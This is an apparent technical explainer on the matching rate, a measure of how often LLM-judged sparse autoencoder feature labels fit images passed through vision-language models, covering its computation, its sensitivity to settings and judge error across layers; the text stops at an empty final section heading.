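# Matching rate as a measure of how interpretable sparse autoencoder features are, and how it depends on the layer

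## Background: layers, sparse autoencoders and feature labels

The matching rate measures how well the written descriptions of a neural network's internal features fit the inputs that activate those features. It is roughly the share of inputs for which at least one of the most strongly active features has a description that fits. So far it has mainly been used on images that pass through language models. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) devised the measurement in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* but did not name it. They wanted to find out at what depth a language model represents an image in the terms it already uses for text. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) adopted it under the name "matching rate" in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* and used it to score their own training method, VISTA (Visual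 Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment).

Both studies report a separate matching rate for each layer of the model, and the rate can differ greatly between layers. To interpret these rates, the reader needs to know what a layer is, what a sparse autoencoder computes from it, where the feature descriptions come from, and how an image gets into a language model.

### Layers and the residual stream

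A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe each layer as two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $x_l$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, then

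$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the output of the attention step and $m_l$ the output of the MLP. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The residual stream has the same length at every depth, so researchers can examine it after any layer. After the first layer it holds little beyond the token itself, but by the twentieth it holds the results of much computation about the context. Attention in these models carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model that both matching-rate studies rely on most, has 26 layers.

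### What a sparse autoencoder does

The individual numbers in a residual stream vector are hard for people to interpret, because a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much smaller network meant to find better units. It rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is called a feature, and the whole set is the SAE's dictionary. Some papers use the word "latent" instead of "feature". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) do so in *Gemma Scope* to distinguish the learned direction from any concept it may represent.

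Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in the vector $x$, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $h$ has one entry, the activation, for each feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary directions, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small:

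$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by $\lambda$. This second term pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero.

A two-dimensional example shows the trade-off between exact reconstruction and sparsity. Suppose the dictionary has three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions with offsets of −5, −5 and −1, $b_D$ is zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For the vector $x = (3, 4)$, the encoder computes $3 - 5 = -2$, $4 - 5 = -1$ and $1.8 + 3.2 - 1 = 4$. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so $h = (0, 0, 4)$ and the reconstruction is $4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2)$. The squared error is $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$ and the activation penalty is $0.5 \times 4 = 2$, which gives a loss of 3. The first two directions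 could together reconstruct the vector exactly, with activations 3 and 4, but the penalty would be $0.5 \times 7 = 3.5$, so the less exact description with one feature has the lower loss.

Now suppose $x = (4, -3)$, a vector with the same norm that points in a different direction. All three encoder values are negative, so no feature activates, the reconstruction is zero and the error is 25. An SAE can be applied to any vector of the right dimension, but its output is useful only for vectors that resemble its training data.

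Real dictionaries are far larger. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained and released SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and the larger, 42-layer Gemma 2 9B. The smallest have 16,384 features each and were trained on 4 billion tokens of text. These SAEs differ slightly from the standard form. They replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which keeps an activation only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature, and their loss penalizes the number of active features regardless of how large the activations are. As in standard SAEs, nearly all features are zero on a given token.

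Each of these SAEs belongs to one layer. The dictionaries for layers 5 and 18 come from separate training runs on different vectors, so feature 300 in one has no connection with feature 300 in the other. With the smallest dictionaries, the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B alone has $26 \times 16{,}384$, or about 426,000, features. A curve of the matching rate across layers therefore compares 26 dictionaries, each with its own descriptions, as well as 26 stages in the processing of one image.

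### Where the labels come from

The training loss has no term for meaning, so someone has to work out after training what each numbered direction responds to. The usual method is to look at the text on which a feature activates. In two simple examples from *DECODE* (2026), a feature that activates on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" evidently tracks mathematics, and one that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks misspellings. The resulting short description of what a feature responds to is its label.

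Sparse autoencoders can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model writes the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each feature activated. They then showed a second model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. The second model was asked for a concise description of what the passages had in common. They estimated that labeling a million features would cost about 200 dollars. To check a label, they gave it to another model and measured how well that model could distinguish passages that activate the feature from passages that do not.

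The labels used by Kravets and colleagues come from Neuronpedia, a public website and open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. It gives each feature a page with the passages that activate it most and the output words it promotes. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors, including the Gemma Scope dictionaries and a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One feature can have several labels because the site supports several labelling methods and models. According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), the default labels come from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, while labels from stronger models such as GPT-5 are also available. A label can be based on little evidence. One of the site's own methods, *np_max-act*, gives the labelling model only the top activating tokens and 24 tokens of text around each. Neuronpedia warns that automatic labelling often fails to describe a feature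 accurately.

Some of these failures come from the choice of passages. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations tend to be crisp but too narrow, because they miss cases where the feature is active more weakly. Labels written from passages across the whole range of activation can be too broad to capture anything specific. *SAGE* (2025) adds that labels produced in a single pass often go untested, and that they fail for features that respond to several distinct patterns.

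Other features are hard to describe briefly in terms of their inputs. Paulo and colleagues report one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple pattern in the text that activates it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a subtler defect, feature absorption. Every active feature adds to the loss, so an SAE can lower its loss by folding a general concept into a specific one. For example, it may learn one feature for pigs and another for mammals other than pigs, instead of one for pigs and one for all mammals. Labelling the second feature "mammals" would wrongly imply that it activates on pigs, and the labelling model may never have been given a passage that shows the error.

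A label can describe a feature correctly and still be so general that it would describe many other features, and many inputs, just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels; 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features across 18 layers of two models. The 82.1% figure is not a reliable estimate for a whole dictionary, because the experts had labelled many features from the same conceptual region, as McCann acknowledges for the Gemma part of the collection. McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap more, but did not test this.

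### Images inside a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest way to build one. The researchers connected an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into vectors) to a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, using a single linear map. They froze both networks, meaning that training left their weights unchanged, and trained only the map, on the task of writing captions. The map's outputs enter the language model where word vectors normally would, although they correspond to no word. With the better image encoders, the captions and answers were competitive with those of models whose other parts had also been trained. Merullo and colleagues concluded that vision models and language models organise concepts similarly enough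 for a linear map to translate between them.

Venhoff and colleagues built their model on this plan. The image encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and the language model is Gemma-2-2b-it, the version of Gemma 2 2B that Google tuned to follow instructions. The encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which makes a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches, and produces a vector $v_i$ for each. The trained linear map, or adapter, is a matrix $P$ that converts it to the length the language model expects:

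$$e_i = P v_i$$

The 256 results are the visual tokens. They come directly after the marker that opens the input and before the user's question, and they pass through all 26 layers as word vectors do, each with its own residual stream. Attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the question cannot affect the visual tokens. For example, the word "dog" in the question cannot activate a dog feature on a visual token. Information can still move from one visual token to a later one, so a feature active at a patch may not relate to what that patch shows.

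Venhoff and colleagues trained the adapter on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instructions about images, paired with answers. The model works, but less well than one whose language model was also trained on images. On GQA, a test of questions about pictures, it answered 39.6% correctly, while LLaVA-1.5, which is larger and whose language model was trained on images, answered 62.0%. Kravets and colleagues kept the architecture and training data but tried two more image encoders and two larger language models. For VISTA, they also added a term to the adapter's training loss.

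The text dictionaries are usable because the language model is frozen. It processes text exactly as it did before the image encoder was attached, so the dictionaries fit it as well as they did then. If training had changed its weights, the vectors in its residual stream would have shifted, and the old directions and labels might no longer have fitted even for text. Replacing them would take a lot of computation. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Kravets and colleagues put the relabelling for Gemma 2 2B alone at about half a million requests to a language model. The fit is slightly less than perfect, though Venhoff and colleagues call it perfect, because Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs for the 2B model on the version without instruction tuning, which is a close relative of the model under study.

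A larger uncertainty is whether the feature labels apply to visual tokens. These tokens have the right length, so an SAE can process them at any layer and return a list of active features with their labels. But the SAE was trained only on text, and the adapter was trained only to make the language model give the right answers. Neither kind of training required a visual token to resemble the vectors of a text about the same scene. The SAE's dictionary may represent the token poorly, as with the second vector in the toy example, or the token may activate features whose labels are unrelated to the picture. A photograph of a dog might activate a feature labelled as concerning dogs or one labelled as concerning contract law. The SAE performs the same arithmetic in both cases, so someone has to compare the label with the picture to tell whether it fits. The matching rate measures how often the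 label of a strongly active feature describes the image.

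## How the matching rate is computed

To compute the matching rate, researchers need a judge, a separate model that can read text and look at pictures and that decides whether a label fits an input. For layer $l$, the rate is

$$R(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(i,l)$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs. The term $m(i,l)$ is 1 if the judge accepts at least one of the $k$ top labels for input $i$ at layer $l$, and 0 if it rejects them all. The top labels are those of the $k$ features that activate most strongly on the input. Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues describe this quantity in words, and both set $k$ to 3.

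Each input counts as a yes or a no, so an image with three fitting labels counts the same as an image with one. Both studies average over 1,000 inputs, so the standard error of the rate is at most $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points. This includes only the error from sampling the images, and other choices in the procedure can change the rate by much more.

### From an image to a verdict

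The researchers first run the vision-language model on an image and save the residual stream vector of each of the 256 visual tokens after every layer. The SAE for layer $l$ then encodes each vector from that layer separately, giving an activation $h_{t,j}$ for every visual token $t$ and feature $j$. With a dictionary of 16,384 features, one image yields about 4.2 million activations per layer, most of them zero if the SAE works as intended.

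Next, these activations have to become one score per feature. The natural reading of both papers is that the score is the highest activation the feature reaches anywhere in the image:

$$s_j = \max_{t}\, h_{t,j}$$

Venhoff and colleagues then discard any feature that is active on more than 5% of their images, or on more than 0.5% of the text from which the labels were written. They do this to exclude features that respond to a large share of all inputs and have no clear meaning. The filter needs a pass over the whole image collection before anyone can select features for a single image, and each layer needs its own pass because each layer has its own dictionary.

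The researchers take the three highest-scoring features from those that remain, look up their labels, and give the labels and the image to the judge. The judge returns a single verdict for the three labels together.

Take an invented photograph of a brown dog on a beach with a red frisbee in its mouth. Suppose that after layer 18 the six features with the highest scores are these:

| Label | Highest activation | Sum over 256 tokens | Images where active | Text where active |
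|---|---|---|---|---|
| openings of documents | 90 | 1,400 | 96% | 0.2% |
| commas in lists | 52 | 700 | 4% | 3.0% |
| contracts and legal terms | 35 | 35 | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| dogs and dog breeds | 31 | 360 | 3% | 0.04% |
| coasts and beaches | 27 | 1,700 | 2% | 0.03% |
| sports equipment | 22 | 60 | 1.5% | 0.06% |

The filter removes "openings of documents" because that feature is active on 96% of the images, and "commas in lists" because it is active on 3% of the text. The top three features are now contracts, dogs and beaches. The photograph has nothing to do with contracts, but the other two labels fit, so the judge answers yes and $m = 1$. If the judge answers yes for 540 of 1,000 images at layer 18, then $R(18) = 0.54$. For layer 17, the researchers use the same model run and repeat the later steps with that layer's SAE and labels.

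### The set-up of the two studies

Venhoff and colleagues measured the rate on one model, the combination of CLIP and Gemma-2-2b-it described above. They used 1,000 examples, each with an image, an instruction and an answer. The examples appear to come from the instruction data used to train the adapter, and the paper mentions no held-out portion. This probably matters little, because the adapter is a single linear map and has little capacity to memorise individual images.

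For this measurement, Venhoff and colleagues judged only features from the visual tokens. They left out the tokens of the user's question because a question such as "What is the dog holding?" activates features about dogs whether or not the model has correctly interpreted the picture.

The researchers also built a text-only baseline. For each example, they wrote "Consider the following information:", followed by the answer and then the question, and ran this text through Gemma-2-2b-it without any image. They then analysed the activations in the same way, leaving out the marker that opens the text. The baseline indicates how often the procedure finds a fitting label when the model receives the content as text, the form its SAEs were trained on. It is an imperfect ceiling because the text includes the question, so labels can match objects that the question names, an effect the researchers kept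 out of the visual measurement. A one-word answer, on the other hand, gives the SAE very little of the picture's content.

Kravets and colleagues covered more models, combining each of three image encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA) with each of three language models (Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct). DINOv2 learned from images alone, and I-JEPA learned to predict the representation of one part of an image from another part. Unlike CLIP, neither learned from captions, so the adapter has to supply the whole connection between images and words.

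All three encoders produce 256 patch vectors. CLIP and DINOv2 also produce a class token, a vector that represents the whole image. Venhoff and colleagues drop it, but Kravets and colleagues do not say whether they do. If Kravets and colleagues kept it, some of the top features could come from the class token rather than from any patch.

They trained each combination with and without the SAE constraint, the addition to the adapter's training loss that defines VISTA. The constraint penalises visual tokens that the text SAEs reconstruct badly:

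$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e_v^l) - e_v^l \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$$

Here $e_v^l$ denotes the visual tokens after layer $l$, $\mathrm{SAE}_l(e_v^l)$ is their reconstruction, and $M$ is the set of layers the constraint applies to. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the correct caption or answer. Training can lower the total only by changing the adapter. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the constraint pushes the adapter towards outputs like $(3, 4)$, which the SAE reconstructed well, and away from outputs like $(4, -3)$.

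In their lay summary, Kravets and colleagues describe this as making image patches expressible in the vocabulary the language model already uses for text. The loss requires somewhat less, because it falls whenever the SAE can rebuild a visual token, whichever features it uses. A patch showing a dog could be rebuilt from features about contract law and score just as well. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ penalizes that outcome, since the model must still describe the dog. Training uses neither the labels nor the judge's verdicts, so a higher matching rate under the constraint is an empirical finding rather than a consequence of how the loss is defined.

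The matching rate influenced one design choice, which was how many layers to constrain. Kravets and colleagues averaged the rate over the layers they measured and weighed it against the model's mean score on four benchmarks. They tested only some sets of layers, and only for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it, because a full search would have taken too much computation. They chose the first five layers, where benchmark performance stayed closest to that of the unconstrained model, and used the same five for the other model combinations.

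The protocols compare as follows:

| | Venhoff and colleagues | Kravets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoders | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP ViT-L/14, DINOv2 ViT-L/14, I-JEPA ViT-H/14 |
| Language models | Gemma-2-2b-it | Gemma-2-2B-it, Gemma-2-9B-it, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| SAEs | Gemma Scope, width not stated | Gemma Scope with about 16,000 features; Llama Scope with eight times as many features as the vector has entries |
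| Inputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frequency filter | over 5% of images or over 0.5% of text | none mentioned |
| Top features | 3 | 3 |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite |
| Condition for a match | a label "strongly matches" a concept in the image | a label accurately represents a concept visible in the image |
| Comparison | text-only baseline | same model without the SAE constraint |

Neither paper includes the judge's full prompt, and the two conditions in the table may not be equally strict. The larger study may have used a small judge partly because of cost. If Kravets and colleagues judged every layer of all nine combinations, with and without the constraint, they needed about 600,000 verdicts.

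Matching rates from the two studies are not directly comparable because the judge and the condition differ, and the filter may differ too. Comparisons within one study are safer. For example, when Kravets and colleagues compare an adapter trained with the constraint to one trained without it, the SAEs, labels and judge stay the same, and only the visual tokens change.

### What the settings do to the rate

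The number of top features, $k$, has the most predictable effect. Raising it never lowers the rate, provided that the judge assesses each label independently of the others in the list. In the beach example, the strongest remaining feature is the one about contracts, so $k = 1$ gives no match and $k = 2$ gives a match. A larger $k$ also makes it more likely that a label fits by chance.

Because one fitting label is enough, the rate leaves open how many of the top labels fit. Let $p$ be the average share of top labels that the judge would accept if it considered them one at a time. An image with $c$ acceptable labels contributes $c/k$ to $p$, and it contributes 1 to the matching rate if $c$ is at least 1. It follows that

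$$p \le R \le k\,p$$

With $k = 3$, a matching rate of 0.60 is compatible with any $p$ from 0.20 to 0.60. At the low end, two of every three top labels on the matched images are wrong, as are all the labels on the other images.

The frequency filter can raise or lower the matching rate. Without it, the top three features for the beach photograph would be those about documents, commas and contracts, and the match would disappear. But some frequent features have labels so broad that a lenient judge would accept them for almost any picture, and removing those lowers the rate. The filter can also remove features that work well. If one picture in ten shows a dog, a feature that responded to every dog and nothing else would exceed the 5% limit, so whether a label is available for one image depends on what the other images show.

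The limits are also stricter than they seem. If a feature counts as active on an image whenever any of the 256 visual tokens activates it, then a feature that fires on one token in every twentieth image is already at the limit, although it is active on only one visual token in 5,120. For text, Venhoff and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.5% refers to tokens or to longer passages. Kravets and colleagues report that a text token activates 0.48% of the dictionary on average, so the average feature is active on 0.48% of text tokens. If the limit refers to tokens, it is almost exactly at that average. Most features would probably still pass, because a few very frequent ones usually raise the average. Venhoff and colleagues do not report how many features the filter removes at each layer, so it is unclear how much of the change in the matching rate between layers comes from the filter.

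Pooling, the step that reduces 256 activations per feature to one score, determines what kind of feature reaches the judge. Taking the maximum favours features with one very strong activation. The contracts feature in the example ranks first after filtering, although it is active on only one token, perhaps by accident. If the researchers summed the activations over all tokens instead, the three strongest features would be beaches, dogs and sports equipment, and the contracts feature would drop out. But summing favours features for things that fill a large part of the picture, such as sand and sky. The feature for a small object in one corner could fail to reach the judge even if the model represents the object well.

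With maximum pooling, the matching rate depends on a very small part of each image. Kravets and colleagues counted how many different visual tokens supplied an image's strongest activations across the layers of Gemma-2-2B-it. Out of 256 patches, the average was about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA and 9 for DINOv2. They interpret the higher numbers as meaning that I-JEPA and DINOv2 activate more concepts per image. That is plausible, but they counted tokens, and one token can activate several features. Pooling also discards position, so a dog feature counts as a match even if its strongest activation falls on a patch of sand instead of the dog.

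The text-only baseline adds another complication, because a sentence or two may contain only 30 or 40 tokens. A maximum over 256 visual tokens is more likely to include a stray activation than a maximum over 40 text tokens, even if a stray activation is equally likely on each visual or text token.

The effect of a larger dictionary is harder to predict. Kravets and colleagues note that a rare visual concept may have no feature of its own and may activate a broader one instead, and they expect VISTA to benefit from larger SAEs as these become available. A picture of a lighthouse is more likely to get a precise label if the dictionary has a feature for lighthouses than if the nearest feature is for buildings. But more specific labels are also easier to get wrong. For a picture of a spaniel, a strict judge would accept "dogs" but reject "golden retrievers". A small dictionary with vague labels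 could therefore reach a higher matching rate than a large one with exact labels.

Width can also affect what share of features the frequency filter removes. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, an average activation frequency of 0.48% means that about 79 features are active per token. If a dictionary of 65,536 features also had 79 active per token, the average feature would be active on only 0.12% of tokens, and a fixed limit of 0.5% would probably remove a smaller share of the features. Neither study varied the width while holding the language model fixed. The LLaMA and Gemma SAEs differ in width and in who trained them, so a difference in matching rate between the two model families could come from the SAEs as well as from the language models.

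### Other meanings of "matching"

In other research on sparse autoencoders, "matching" usually means pairing the features of one dictionary with those of another, whereas the matching rate compares labels with inputs. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pair features across the layers of Gemma 2. They look for the one-to-one assignment that makes the weights of paired features as similar as possible, which requires no input data. Their "Matching Score" is the probability that paired features activate together. They also had a language model compare the labels of paired features and classify their meanings as the same, possibly the same or different. It classified almost no pairs as the same in the first layers, but the number began to rise after the tenth.

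Other researchers match features between SAEs trained separately on the same layer, to find out whether a second training run would find the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the features in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens had close counterparts in the 500-million-token SAE, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million. More data did not consistently improve the automated interpretability score, which measures how well feature labels predict activation on new text. Labels can therefore be about equally accurate in two SAEs that share few features.

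Two paired features may also point in nearly the same direction and still respond to different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested for this in image-encoder SAEs trained from different random starting points. Li separately removed each feature in a pair from the encoder's computation and compared the effects on the encoder's output. The two effects nearly agreed for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the encoder, the layer and the size of the dictionary, and for none of the pairs when Li shuffled the partners. Li could not determine whether features that pass this test keep the same name in both SAEs, because too few features could be named from the available object annotations.

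## What counts as a match

Every step before the verdict is arithmetic, but the verdict depends on how strictly the judge applies a short condition. Venhoff and colleagues require a label to match a concept in the image strongly, and Kravets and colleagues require it to represent a visible concept accurately. Both conditions are easy to apply to the label "dogs and dog breeds" and a photograph of a dog, but many other pairs of label and image are harder to judge.

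### Labels that fit loosely or by accident

The labels describe text, so it can be unclear whether an image matches one. Kravets and colleagues give the example of a feature labeled "terms and concepts related to birds". A photograph of a sparrow contains a bird but no terms, so the judge has to read the label as "birds". That is reasonable, but grammatical labels are more ambiguous. Someone could argue that a picture of three dogs fits "plural nouns", the most common label in McCann's collection, and neither matching-rate paper gives a rule for such cases.

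Suppose the label is "cats" and the photograph shows a dog. The judge should reject the label under either condition, but this is a different failure from labeling the same photograph "contracts and legal terms". The feature may respond to pets in general and have too narrow a label, a fault that Paulo and colleagues found in labels written from only the strongest activations. Or the dictionary may have no good feature for this dog, so the nearest one activates instead. In both cases the feature carries some information about the photograph, but the matching rate counts the photograph as a complete failure unless another top label fits.

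The label "animals" has the opposite problem. It is true of the dog photograph, and most judges would accept it, although one that applied "strongly matches" strictly might not. But it narrows down the picture much less than "dogs" does. If a label fits a share $q$ of all images in the collection, learning that it fits a particular image provides $\log_2(1/q)$ bits of information. If dogs appear in 5% of the images and animals in 25%, a match on "dogs" provides 4.3 bits and a match on "animals" provides 2 bits, but the matching rate counts both matches equally.

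"Building structure and layout" is vaguer still. It is hard to call this label wrong for a street scene, since the buildings do have a structure and a layout, but it names no particular thing in the picture. Kravets and colleagues exclude labels like this one from a separate test of where features activate, because they correspond to no object class. They mention no such exclusion for the matching rate, so a label too broad for that test can still count as a match.

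A label can also fit the image but not the patch that activated the feature. In a CLIP example from Kravets and colleagues, the "cat" feature activates on a background patch while the cat is elsewhere in the image. The judge sees the whole image and accepts the label. Whether this should count as a match depends on the research question. Venhoff and colleagues asked whether the model represents an image in the terms it uses for text. A background token that carries "cat" is fair evidence that it does, since the image encoder passes information between patches. The label is misleading for someone who wants to know what a particular patch contributes.

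A wrong label is hardest to detect when it happens to fit the picture. Suppose a feature responds to travel writing, but the passages given to the labelling model all mentioned the sea, so the model labelled it "beaches". If the feature activates on a beach photograph for some unrelated reason, the judge will accept the label. A stricter prompt would not help, because the judge receives only the label and the picture, which agree. To find the mistake, researchers would have to examine other inputs that activate the feature, such as photographs of mountains or hotel rooms.

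### How far a judge agrees with people

Neither Venhoff and colleagues nor Kravets and colleagues report checking their judge against human verdicts. The closest available evidence comes from *LATENTLENS*, in which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) use a different method to describe visual tokens. They run captions through the same language model and describe each token with the words whose vectors lie closest to it. Their score, like the matching rate, requires at least one of several descriptions to fit, but they use five descriptions and judge one patch at a time.

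Their judge is GPT-5. It receives the image with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the boxed region, and the five candidate words. The prompt asks it to sort the words that fit into three groups:

- Concrete words name something visible in the box, such as an object, a colour, a texture or printed text.
- Abstract words name a related idea, such as an emotion, an activity or a quality.
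- Global words name something visible in the picture but outside the box.

The judge calls a token interpretable if at least one word falls in any group, which settles some hard cases. "Cat" on a patch of background is a global match if there is a cat elsewhere in the image. "Animals" on a patch of dog would pass as concrete or abstract. Even "cat" for a dog might pass, because the abstract group includes anything "semantically related to the region or the whole image context". This standard is much looser than the one stated in either matching-rate study.

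Krojer and colleagues needed about three months to develop this judge. They found it more reliable with single words than with the full phrases the words came from. It more often read too much or too little into phrases, and its reasoning sometimes found associations that may not have existed. This matters for the matching rate because SAE labels are usually phrases.

To validate the judge, the authors annotated 1,020 cases themselves, with an average of 1.8 annotators per case. The cases covered their own method and two older ones that often return unrelated words, so the sample included many clear failures. The judge agreed with the majority of the annotators in 84.4% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

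$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotators each kept their overall share of yes verdicts but distributed them independently. For example, if both accepted 60% of cases, they would agree by chance on $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ of them. Krojer and colleagues report a kappa of 0.68, which implies an expected agreement of about 0.51. The observed agreement is therefore roughly two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They call this "substantial", the customary term for kappas between 0.61 and 0.80.

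Whether a rate comes out too high or too low depends on the direction of the judge's disagreements with people, which kappa does not measure. Take 1,000 cases of which people accept 500. Judge A accepts 422 of those 500 and 78 of the others, so its rate is also 50%. Judge B accepts all 500 and another 156, so its rate is 65.6%. Both judges disagree with people 156 times and have a kappa of 0.69. Krojer and colleagues do not break down their judge's disagreements by direction. They also give no figure for agreement among the annotators, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judge and how much from cases on which people also differ. They acknowledge that what counts as a meaningful description depends on the task and the context.

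Agreement may not be the same for the matching rate. Both studies use other judges, the labels are longer, and the judge considers the entire image instead of a marked region. False acceptances could be more common with a whole image because it contains more things that a label could fit than one patch and its neighbours do.

### How broad the accepted descriptions are

The three groups also give some idea of how specific the matches are. In Krojer and colleagues' results, 65% to 75% of the accepted words were concrete, and the rest were split about evenly between abstract and global words. The concrete words were often colours, with "black", "white" and "gray" the most frequent. The most frequent abstract words were "foreground", "background" and "backdrop", which would fit a large share of photographs.

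One of their experiments shows how much such words can raise a score. They trained one model to answer questions of the form "Where is the object?" with either "top" or "bottom", a much narrower task than the usual one of writing captions. The share of interpretable tokens fell from a little over 70% to roughly 40%, and none of the five closest words were the same as before. The remaining tokens passed because of a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Judged by the score alone, this model would seem to have kept more than half of its interpretability, although the accepted words describe almost nothing particular to the image.

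Vague labels can also inflate the matching rate, and the frequency filter that Venhoff and colleagues apply only partly fixes this. The filter removes features that activate on many images, but a feature that activates on few images can still have a label that would fit many. For example, a feature labelled "visual details and descriptions" might activate on only 1% of images and so pass the filter, and a lenient judge would accept the label for every one of those images.

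### What errors by the judge do to the rate

Let $t$ be the true share of images for which at least one top label fits, by whatever standard the researchers intend. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge accepts an image when a label does fit, and $f$ the probability that it accepts one when none does. The measured rate is then

$$R = s\,t + f\,(1 - t)$$

With $t = 0.50$, $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.10$, the rate is $0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50$. The judge's missed matches and false matches happen to cancel, so the rate equals $t$. If $f$ rises to 0.30, the rate becomes $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$, although the features and their labels fit the images no better.

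A value of 0.30 does not require a careless judge. The judge considers three labels, and one false acceptance is enough. If it wrongly accepts each unfitting label with probability $g$, independently of the others, then

$$f = 1 - (1 - g)^3$$

and $g = 0.11$ already gives $f = 0.30$. A judge that correctly rejects 89% of unfitting labels one at a time would still accept three in ten of the images that it should reject.

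False acceptances distort the measured rate most when few labels fit. With $t = 0.10$, $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$, the measured rate $R$ is $0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36$, and three quarters of the recorded matches are false. A low rate is therefore less reliable than a high one, even though its sampling error is no larger. These errors also shrink the differences between layers. If $s$ and $f$ stay constant, a change in $t$ changes $R$ by only $s - f$ times as much, so with these values a real rise of 50 points from one layer to another would be measured as a rise of 30.

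If $f$ changes from layer to layer, the matching rate can change even when the true share does not. Suppose that features in early layers respond mostly to particular words and features in later layers to whole topics. The later labels would then be broader, and the judge would accept more of them by mistake. In the example above, a change in $f$ from 0.10 to 0.30 would raise the rate by 10 points between two layers with the same true share, far more than the sampling error of at most 1.6 points. Adding images would not reduce this error, because it affects every image in the same way.

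Neither matching-rate study reports how broad the labels are at each layer. Krojer and colleagues found that the proportions of concrete, abstract and global matches stayed nearly constant across layers in the nine models whose language model they kept frozen. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about 26 separately labelled dictionaries, because they drew the descriptions for every layer from one collection of captions. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the concrete share fell to 62% in the last layers while the abstract share rose.

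Comparisons at a single layer are safer than comparisons across layers, but label breadth can still bias them. The SAE constraint changes which features reach the top three. If the new features tend to have broader labels, part of the increase in the matching rate comes from the judge accepting broader labels more readily.

Researchers could correct for these errors by having people judge a sample of images at each layer. From the sample they could estimate $s$ and $f$ and then solve the equation for the true share:

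$$t = \frac{R - f}{s - f}$$

The sample would have to be fairly large. With 100 images on which no label fits, an estimate of $f = 0.30$ has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Using 100 for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B-it would take 2,600 such images, plus those needed to estimate $s$. A few layers, such as one early, one in the middle and one late, would be enough to show whether the judge becomes more lenient with depth.

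### Checking where the feature activates

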